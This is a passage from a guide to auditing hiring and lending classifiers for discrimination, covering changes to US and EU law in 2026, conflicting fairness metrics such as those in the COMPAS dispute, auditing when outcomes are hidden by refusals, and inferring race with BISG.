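The commission has begun to act on this view. It rescinded its affirmative-action guidelines effective 6 July 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. The federal regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission has said its withdrawal would not affect how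 other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. An auditor who cites the four-fifths figure should check its current status and name the agency that still uses it.

The commission also voted 2–1 to publish a proposal to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their staff. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that employers must keep reporting until the commission has considered public comments and issued a final rule.

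### Whether impact liability makes employers decide by race

The Office of Legal Counsel bases its constitutional argument on the incentives that liability creates for employers. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be sued over statistical disparities alone will monitor them, and the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit may be to choose people by race. The Office argues that because the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure private employers to do so either.

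The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and discarded the results, so the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim.

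The same reasoning could apply to people who correct classifiers for bias. In the office's view, even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if an employer takes it to alter the racial balance. An opponent could argue that the constraints pymetrics put on its models during training were decisions made because of race. The 1991 Act had already made some methods unlawful by forbidding employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

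Defenders of impact liability argue that it covers barriers nobody intended. The hospital algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage, but a court looking only for intent would probably find none. Without impact liability, an organisation would have no legal reason to look for such an effect or correct it. Impact liability also doesn't require equal numbers, since an employer can keep a practice that causes a large disparity by showing that the job needs it.

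*Ricci* supports both sides. It shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to act on race, but also that the law already had a remedy for people harmed by that reaction. The opinion relies on court decisions and legal commentary. It does not measure how often employers respond as New Haven did or, equally relevant, how often impact liability removes a pointless barrier. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a court considers it worse to push employers to act on race or to leave pointless barriers in place.

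### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* points out that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't amend Title VII, override the Supreme Court or bind federal judges. The law firm reports that former leaders of federal employment agencies have warned employers against relying on the opinion, because rejected applicants and state authorities can still sue. The federal position in late 2026 depends on the kind of decision being made.

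| Decision | Federal agencies | Disparate-impact claims in court |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | The Justice Department wants liability only where intent is likely | The three-step test in the 1991 Act remains in force |
| Hiring, by age | The June 2026 opinion does not address age | The Supreme Court recognised claims under the age-discrimination law in 2005 |
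| Mortgages and housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact rule | The Supreme Court recognised claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 |
| Other credit | The credit regulator denies that federal credit law covers disparate impact | A court would have to reject the regulator's reading |

If the invented lender offers mortgages, applicants from group B can still bring a federal claim about the 19-point gap without proving intent, but if it offers car loans, they probably have to rely on a state law.

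According to the National Consumer Law Center, every state except Mississippi has a credit-discrimination statute, and those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are particularly strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May 2026. State attorneys general can also bring cases, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. An auditor of a national lender should therefore ask where applicants live, and may need to report results state by state.

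Some states have also passed laws specifically about AI. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case tests whether the company that makes a classifier can be liable along with the employers that use it. Workday sells software that employers use to score, sort and screen job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability, and four other applicants over 40 have joined the age claim. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), they say that Workday's features led to widespread rejections without an interview.

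Mobley argues that Workday, which never considered employing him itself, acted as an agent of the employers that did. In July 2024 the court allowed his claims to proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). If that theory succeeds at trial, vendors will have their own reason to audit the models they sell, instead of leaving audits to each customer.

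On 16 May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. The court considered whether Workday "recommends" applicants and whether a single policy affected everyone in the group. Some employers could turn features on or off, so their applicants may have faced different systems. Auditors of any widely sold classifier have the same problem, so they need each customer's settings as well as the vendor's model.

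Certification allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants, who may number in the millions and had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Neither the certification nor a 6 March 2026 order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the newest complaint decided whether the software discriminated. Some commentators treated the order as a major ruling, but Bussing read it and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that little had changed.

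The case has since widened to include claims under California law. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss them, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Applicants who can't rely on a federal agency may therefore be able to sue under the law of the vendor's home state.

In another ruling in the case, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over, according to Law360. A company that tests its models under its lawyers' direction may therefore be able to withhold the results from people who sue it. This may encourage candid internal testing, but outsiders can't count on seeing the results and may have to run their own tests. Before starting, an auditor should settle in writing who will own the findings and who may publish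 them.

### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, with civil penalties for violations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require figures by age, so a complete audit under this law would give a court no evidence on the main claim against Workday, which is age discrimination.

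Head and Metaxa reported that very few employers have published an audit. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In his December 2025 report, he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

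The department had the most trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). From outside, an employer that breaks the law by posting nothing looks the same as one that has no such tool. Applicants can't easily complain, because they often don't know that software screened them. A regulator would have to ask employers what they use, instead of waiting for complaints or searching employers' websites.

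The low publication rate also limits what can be learned about hiring software from the published audits. Employers with large disparities have the most reason not to publish, so the published ratios may look better than is typical.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

In European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To test for that disadvantage, an auditor often needs data that the organisation is not normally allowed to hold.

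The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special-category data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions, each with its own conditions, include explicit consent, laws that permit processing for reasons of substantial public interest, legal claims and scientific research. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an auditor can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary rules for personal data. The auditor needs an exception only for traits such as ethnicity or disability.

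The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for bias testing. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include many classifiers used in hiring and consumer lending. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, whether or not the system is high-risk. A bank that buys its credit classifier from a vendor can now rely on the exception directly.

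The processing has to be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Outside the duties of high-risk providers, the bias also has to be of a kind likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions then apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- the organisation limits re-use of the data technically and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
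- only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner;
- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Two of these conditions could hamper an audit. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write the analysis and have the bank's own staff run it, but would have to trust them to run it correctly. The requirement to delete the data makes it harder to repeat an audit after the model changes, or to check an old result that someone disputes. The auditor should at least keep the code and the counts for each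 group, as long as the counts don't identify anyone.

Article 4a lets organisations look for bias but does not oblige them to. It expressly rules out any new duty for deployers and for providers of systems that aren't high-risk. It covers only an organisation's work on its own systems, so a campaign group cannot use it to demand data from a bank.

### What the data-protection authorities objected to

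The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, reviewed the draft in January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the wider exception in principle. They reasoned that collecting sensitive data creates risks for the people in the dataset, but that undetected bias may harm far more people once a system is in use. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could include every system capable of serious harm.

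The authorities mainly objected that the European Commission's draft had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and with "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. They wanted "strictly necessary" to apply to everyone. They also feared that organisations would abuse a loosely defined exception, so they asked lawmakers to limit it to systems whose bias could have sufficiently serious effects and to give examples.

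Lawmakers restored strict necessity, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms, and added the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. They did not adopt a separate threshold of seriousness. A company that tests an ordinary marketing classifier for ethnic bias must therefore judge for itself whether the possible harm is serious enough, and a data-protection authority may later disagree. All the GDPR's other conditions still apply, so the company should write down its reasoning before it collects any data.

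### When the high-risk duties begin

Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it. The European Union postponed this requirement, along with most others for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, including hiring and consumer credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
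| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4a already applies, partly so that providers can find and correct bias before the high-risk duties begin. Many existing systems won't have to meet those duties, because a system on the market or in use before the relevant date is covered only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

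A private bank could therefore start using a credit classifier in November 2027 and, if it doesn't change the design, stay outside the high-risk rules for years. An auditor should ask when the system first went into use and how its design has changed since. Discrimination law and the GDPR apply to the bank throughout.

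## Choosing what to measure

The four-fifths rule compares how often a classifier selects people from each group. It doesn't measure whether those selections were correct. An auditor who knows the true outcomes can also compare error rates between groups, and may reach a different conclusion about the same classifier. When base rates differ between groups, no realistic classifier can equalise all the common measures, so the auditor has to decide which matter most for the decision in question.

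### Measures that compare groups

The common group measures each divide one count in the lender's table by another. A positive decision here is an approval.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 900 ÷ 1,200 = 0.75 | 448 ÷ 800 = 0.56 |
| True positive rate | approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 810 ÷ 900 = 0.90 | 384 ÷ 480 = 0.80 |
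| False positive rate | approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30 | 64 ÷ 320 = 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 810 ÷ 900 = 0.90 | 384 ÷ 448 = 0.86 |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of 1. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is below both that and the four-fifths threshold. The ratio can mislead on its own. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.97, well above four-fifths, but the lender would be refusing the second group two and a half times as often. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates along with the ratio.

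Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. The lender meets neither condition, because it approves group A at a higher rate than group B both among people who would repay (90% versus 80%) and among people who would default (30% versus 20%).

Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values. Of the people the lender approved, 10% of group A and 14% of group B would default. The lender might cite these rates in its defence, arguing that if it held group B to a higher standard, B's borrowers should default less often than A's. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a positive predictive value is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it.

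### Calibration, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness

A score is calibrated within groups if, among people with the same score, the share who repay matches that score in every group. Suppose everyone the lender approved scored either 0.85 or 0.95, and both scores matched the actual repayment rates in both groups. If group A's 900 approved applicants split evenly between the two scores, 90% of them would repay. If 416 of group B's 448 scored 0.85 and only 32 scored 0.95, 86% would repay. The positive predictive values differ even though each score means the same thing in both groups and everyone faced the same threshold. The gap could therefore arise without any leniency towards group B, so the lender's defence fails.

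Calibration doesn't guarantee much by itself. If a lender scores everyone without a credit history at their group's average chance of repaying, the scores are calibrated, but the lender can still end up rejecting the whole group. To test calibration, an auditor needs the scores, the decisions, the true outcomes, each person's group, and enough people at each score level.

Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2012 as the requirement that similar individuals receive similar predictions, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). An auditor can test this without knowing anyone's race or whether they repaid a loan, but needs every input and a rule for deciding who counts as similar. Much of the disagreement about fairness becomes disagreement about that rule. For example, whether two applicants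 with the same income and debts but different postcodes count as similar depends on whether postcode is relevant to credit.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Testing for it takes more than swapping the name on an application. If a woman from group B had belonged to group A, she might also have grown up in another district and gone to another school, so the auditor has to change those inputs too. This requires a causal model, which describes which inputs depend on group membership and by how much. Nobody can observe the same person's life in both groups, so records of real people can't fully confirm such a model, and two competent auditors with different models may disagree about the same decision.

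### Why the measures conflict

One equation links the error rates to the base rate, p. In a group of N people, the classifier approves TPR × pN people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p)N who would default, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made well known:

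FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

The right-hand side matches the table for both groups. For group A, where p is 0.75, it is 3 × 1/9 × 0.90 = 0.30. For group B, where p is 0.60, it is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.80 = 0.20.

The first factor is 3 for group A and 1.5 for group B, and the lender can't change it by moving a threshold. If the lender makes two of the other three quantities equal across the groups, the third has to differ. The table shows what happens if the lender leaves group A as it is and tries to give group B the same results.

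| Made equal to group A's | Approved in group B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and positive predictive value | 432 who would repay, 48 who would default | False positive rate of 0.15, half of A's |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | 432 who would repay, 96 who would default | Positive predictive value of 0.82, below A's 0.90 |
| False positive rate and positive predictive value | 864 who would repay, 96 who would default | Impossible, as only 480 people in B would repay |

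Neither feasible option achieves demographic parity. They give group B selection rates of 60% and 66%, against 75% for group A. When both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) × the gap in base rates, here 0.6 × 0.15 = 9 percentage points. This gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which would make its decisions no better than chance at telling them apart.

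Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together at a single threshold. The lender could approve half of each group and have 90% of the approved borrowers repay in both. But it would approve 60% of the good borrowers in group A and 75% in group B. Of the people refused, 60% in group A would have repaid, compared with 30% in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result for whole scores. When base rates differ, only a perfect score can be calibrated and have equal error rates at every threshold, and no score can be calibrated and have the same distribution in both groups.

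### The COMPAS dispute

These conflicts became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Unlike in the lender example, a positive prediction here is bad for the person. A false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again within two years.

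| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score, while white reoffenders had received a low score more often than Black reoffenders. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either race. Flores and colleagues, in their rejoinder *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias. They argued that calibration was the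 proper test and found that COMPAS passed it.

Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records, although the data have faults. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a score with equal positive predictive values for both groups could not also have equal error rates. She also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had proposed because they thought ProPublica's was too low.

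The identity can also be used to work out how much of the gap comes from the base rates. The first factor, p ÷ (1 − p), was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. With everything else equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.91 times as high, mainly because the score also caught 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable but didn't determine its size. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate of 23%, while keeping the positive predictive value at 63%, would have meant catching only 38% of Black reoffenders instead of 72%.

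*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result for scores without a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. In the lender's case, let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of those who would not. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. For group A, 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.75, so y = 3(1 − x). For group B, 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6, so y = 1.5(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

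The proof holds however the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a judge's or a loan officer's estimates. Researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that several definitions of fairness conflict, as Smola and Smola recount.

### How much room the theorems leave

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few auditors would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Possibility of Fairness* that these approximate requirements are fairly loose. When they let false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups, many combinations were possible as long as base rates differed by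 less than 20 points. They regard base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common.

The base rates of groups A and B differ by 15 points. If the lender approved 456 of the 480 people in group B who would repay and 80 of the 320 who would not, B's true positive rate would be 0.95, its false positive rate 0.25 and its positive predictive value 0.85. Each is within 5 points of group A's figure. To achieve this, the lender would have to approve 72 more people in group B who would repay than it does now, and only 16 more who would not. This is mathematically possible, but the lender's data may not be good enough to tell who would repay that accurately.

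The same doubt applies to the experiments that Bell and colleagues ran on five real datasets. They used an optimisation program with access to the true outcomes to pick a set of people that met all three conditions. A solution shows that a fair selection exists, but a classifier using only the inputs might not find it. In some cases there was no solution, including a Ukrainian examination where the base rates were 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men, a gap of only 6.4 points. So small a gap can matter because base rates enter the identity as p ÷ (1 − p), which is 2.7 times as high for those men as for the women, compared with a factor of 2 for the lender's groups. Auditors who judge feasibility by the gap in percentage points can therefore be misled, especially when the outcome is rare.

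In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) present a method that adjusts an existing model's output to keep violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity small at the same time. They report little loss of performance.

Better prediction eases the conflict. For scores that are calibrated across the whole population, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. At the lender, group A makes up 65% of those who would repay and 48% of those who would not, so the multiplier is about 0.17. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves this error unchanged can only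 move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that increases it adds to the total. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so the total can be small even when there are large imbalances.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to how a classifier will treat them, so the rewards attached to its decisions affect how many comply. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold, because the right incentives can equalise the base rates. If compliance is generally harder for one group, that group needs larger rewards, and offering better terms by race would be disparate treatment. The model is still a good reason not to treat group B's 60% as fixed, since a lender that charges B higher interest may be causing some of the defaults it predicts.

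Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' data differ at all, even if base rates are equal, a classifier can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another. However, their definition of a criterion is so broad that it includes comparisons nobody would think unfair. The result is a reason not to certify a system as "fair" without qualification, but it doesn't make the choice of measures arbitrary.

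### Auditing when refusals hide the outcome

Because of selective labels, a real lender would know only that 810 of A's 900 approved applicants repaid and 384 of B's 448. It would not know whether the 300 rejected applicants in group A and the 352 in group B would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they can't observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a hearing.

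The auditor can still compute selection rates, the impact ratio and positive predictive values, and can check calibration above the threshold, but cannot compute the base rates or either error rate for all applicants. A careless auditor might compute them for approved applicants only, which lenders call the "known good-bad" approach. Everyone in that sample received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap between the groups' rates is therefore always zero, however unfair the lender is.

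Without further assumptions, the auditor can only give ranges, because anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid. The true positive rate is between 73% and 100% for group A and between 52% and 100% for group B. These ranges overlap so much that the auditor can't tell which group fares worse.

An assumption about the refused applicants can narrow the range. If the auditor assumes that between 20% and 40% of them would have repaid in each group, the range becomes 87% to 93% for group A and 73% to 85% for group B, so B is worse off whichever values are right. The auditor can also calculate when the gap would vanish. Refused applicants in group B would have to repay at about two-fifths the rate of those in group A, for instance 12% against 30%, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

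Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this approach for cases with many inputs. The auditor sets limits on how far repayment could differ between approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details. Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between approved and refused applicants, a credit score appeared more accurate for people on higher incomes. They calculated how large those differences would need to be for the disparity in accuracy to disappear.

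Lenders often use "reject inference" to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes several versions, such as giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. But if a classifier refuses everyone below a cut-off, there may be no approved applicants who closely resemble those it refused, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. Errors in the estimate can hide discrimination. In group B, 96 of the 352 refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender's model predicted only 42, B's true positive rate would seem to be 90%, the same as A's.

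Some conclusions about alternative rules hold even when outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by selection rates. For some existing rules, they can construct another that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Such a rule would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

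The remaining option is to lend to some of the refused applicants and see whether they repay. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) design such audits in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*. The lender's existing records show that 384 of the 800 applicants in group B, or 48%, were approved and repaid their loans. The auditor needs new data only to estimate B's base rate. If a random sample of the group, including people the classifier would refuse, puts it at 60%, the true positive rate is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. Their method samples each group separately and stops once it has seen enough people with each outcome. In simulations on two standard research datasets, it cost around 50% less than simpler methods.

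Approving applicants who would otherwise be refused, to see whether they repay, could be expensive. About 73 of every 100 refused applicants in group B would default, and halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many outcomes. Das and colleagues count the lender's losses but not the harm to borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. If the lender already approves a random sample of low-scoring applicants, the auditor can use their outcomes instead.

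### Matching the measure to the decision

Choosing what to measure starts with identifying who each error harms. The first three rows of the table are examples from medicine and criminal justice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The last two rows apply the same reasoning to hiring and lending.

| Decision | Main harm to the person | Measure to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test that leads to a closer look | The test misses someone who needs attention | True positive rate |
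| Detention before trial | A court holds someone who would not have offended | False positive rate |
| Risk score that a doctor interprets | The same score means different risks in different groups | Calibration |
| Shortlisting for a job, with labels from past hiring | The employer passes over capable people, and the labels repeat its prejudice | Selection rate and impact ratio |
| Consumer loan | The lender refuses someone who would repay | True positive rate, given as a range |

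The choice of measure also depends on how far the auditor can trust the label. Error rates, positive predictive values and calibration are all calculated as if the label were correct. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. If the auditor can't check the label against a second outcome or fresh ratings, selection rates are safer, because they don't require a label. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, gives this as a reason for their popularity in legal and professional frameworks, but advises checking for unequal base rates before enforcing equal selection rates. Selection rates also don't measure whether the classifier chose the right people within each group.

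A decision may call for more than one measure. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school may want to offer places to different groups at equal rates and to avoid overlooking the pupils who most need help. Reporting a single measure would hide any conflict between those aims. The auditor should name the main measure before seeing the results, or the audited party can pick whichever one it passes.

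For the lender, the auditor would report the range for the true positive rate first, with selection rates and positive predictive values beside it. From the full table, the auditor can calculate that 48 more creditworthy people in group B would get loans if the lender approved them at the same rate as creditworthy people in group A.

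## Obtaining the protected attribute when records lack it

The hypothetical lender has no record of which group each applicant belongs to. It could ask applicants for this attribute, link their records to another source that contains it, have annotators judge it from photographs or files, or infer it from names and addresses.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Consent | Main risk to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
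| Asking people | High for those who answer | A form or survey, plus reminders | Yes | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Linking to another record | High where the match is correct | Access to the record, and the matching work | Given for another purpose, if at all | Many people have no match |
| Having annotators judge | Captures how people look, which may differ from how they identify | Payment for every file | Usually none | Annotators disagree, or share a stereotype |
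| Inferring from name and address | Varies widely between groups | Low, even for millions of people | None | Errors can shrink, enlarge or hide a gap |

### Asking, linking and judging

Applicants who are asked their race know what they would be disclosing and can refuse to answer. Many do refuse, and most applicants in the pymetrics study had not stated their race. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates plummeted at some government agencies that made the question voluntary.

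The timing of the question can also distort the audit. Suppose the lender surveyed people after its decision, and approved applicants were twice as likely to reply as refused ones. Among those who replied, the approval rates would be 86% and 72% instead of 75% and 56%, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.84. If the law allows the lender to ask, it can avoid this by putting the question on the application form, in a section withheld from its staff and the classifier.

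Auditors can link their records to another dataset if some other organization has already collected the protected attribute. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses voter files from six US states that record voters' self-reported race. An auditor could match a lender's customers to such a file by name and address, but would lose people who never registered, who have moved, or who share a name with someone at the same address.

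When no record of the attribute exists, annotators can judge it from appearance, as a dermatologist did for skin type in *Gender Shades*. Their judgement may be what the auditor needs if the suspected discrimination depends on what a landlord or recruiter sees. It would be less useful for a lender whose classifier works from a form without a photograph. In either case, the auditor should have two annotators judge the same sample separately, and compare their answers with how some of the people in the sample describe themselves.

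### Inferring race from a surname and a district

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, is the standard method of inference in the United States. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), for example, applies it to voters in California, which doesn't collect race when people register. The method has four steps:

1. Find each racial group's share of the population in the person's district.
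2. Find how common the person's surname is within each group.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the racial shares for adults in one census tract in Autauga County, Alabama. The table applies BISG to a resident of that tract with the surname Lee, using the tract's real shares but invented surname frequencies.

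| Group | Share of the tract | People called Lee per 10,000 in the group (invented) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.86 | 10 | 8.60 | 71% |
| Black | 0.10 | 20 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.01 | 150 | 1.50 | 12% |
| Hispanic | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | Under 1% |

In this example, the surname is 15 times as common among Asian people as among white people, but so few Asian people live in the tract that most people called Lee there are white. In a district that was 50% white, 30% Asian, 10% Black and 10% Hispanic, someone with the same surname would have an 86% chance of being Asian. The makeup of the population matters in real records too. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) note in *ℓBISG* that most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black.

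Multiplying the two figures is valid only if, within each racial group, surnames don't depend on where people live. This assumption fails if, for example, the Asian residents of one district have mainly Korean ancestry and those of another mainly Indian. A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. It also assumes that first names are unrelated to surnames and districts within each group.

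The method also needs good tables of names. The US Census Bureau publishes racial shares only for surnames that appear at least 100 times, and only for a few broad groups. For anyone with a rarer name, BISG can only return the racial make-up of their district. Most countries have no such tables. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and combine them with data on where each group lives. They tested this on US voter files, the 1900 US census and a Lebanese voter register that records religious sect, and found it about as accurate as methods that rely on name tables.

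### How wrong labels distort the gap

Auditors often turn the probabilities into labels by assigning each person to their most likely group. Suppose this misclassifies a random fifth of the people in each of the lender's groups.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in group A | 960 | 240 |
| Truly in group B | 160 | 640 |
| Approved (rounded) | 810 | 538 |
| Measured approval rate | 72.3% | 61.2% |

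The auditor's mistakes shrink the gap from 19 points to 11 and raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85, which moves the lender above the four-fifths threshold.

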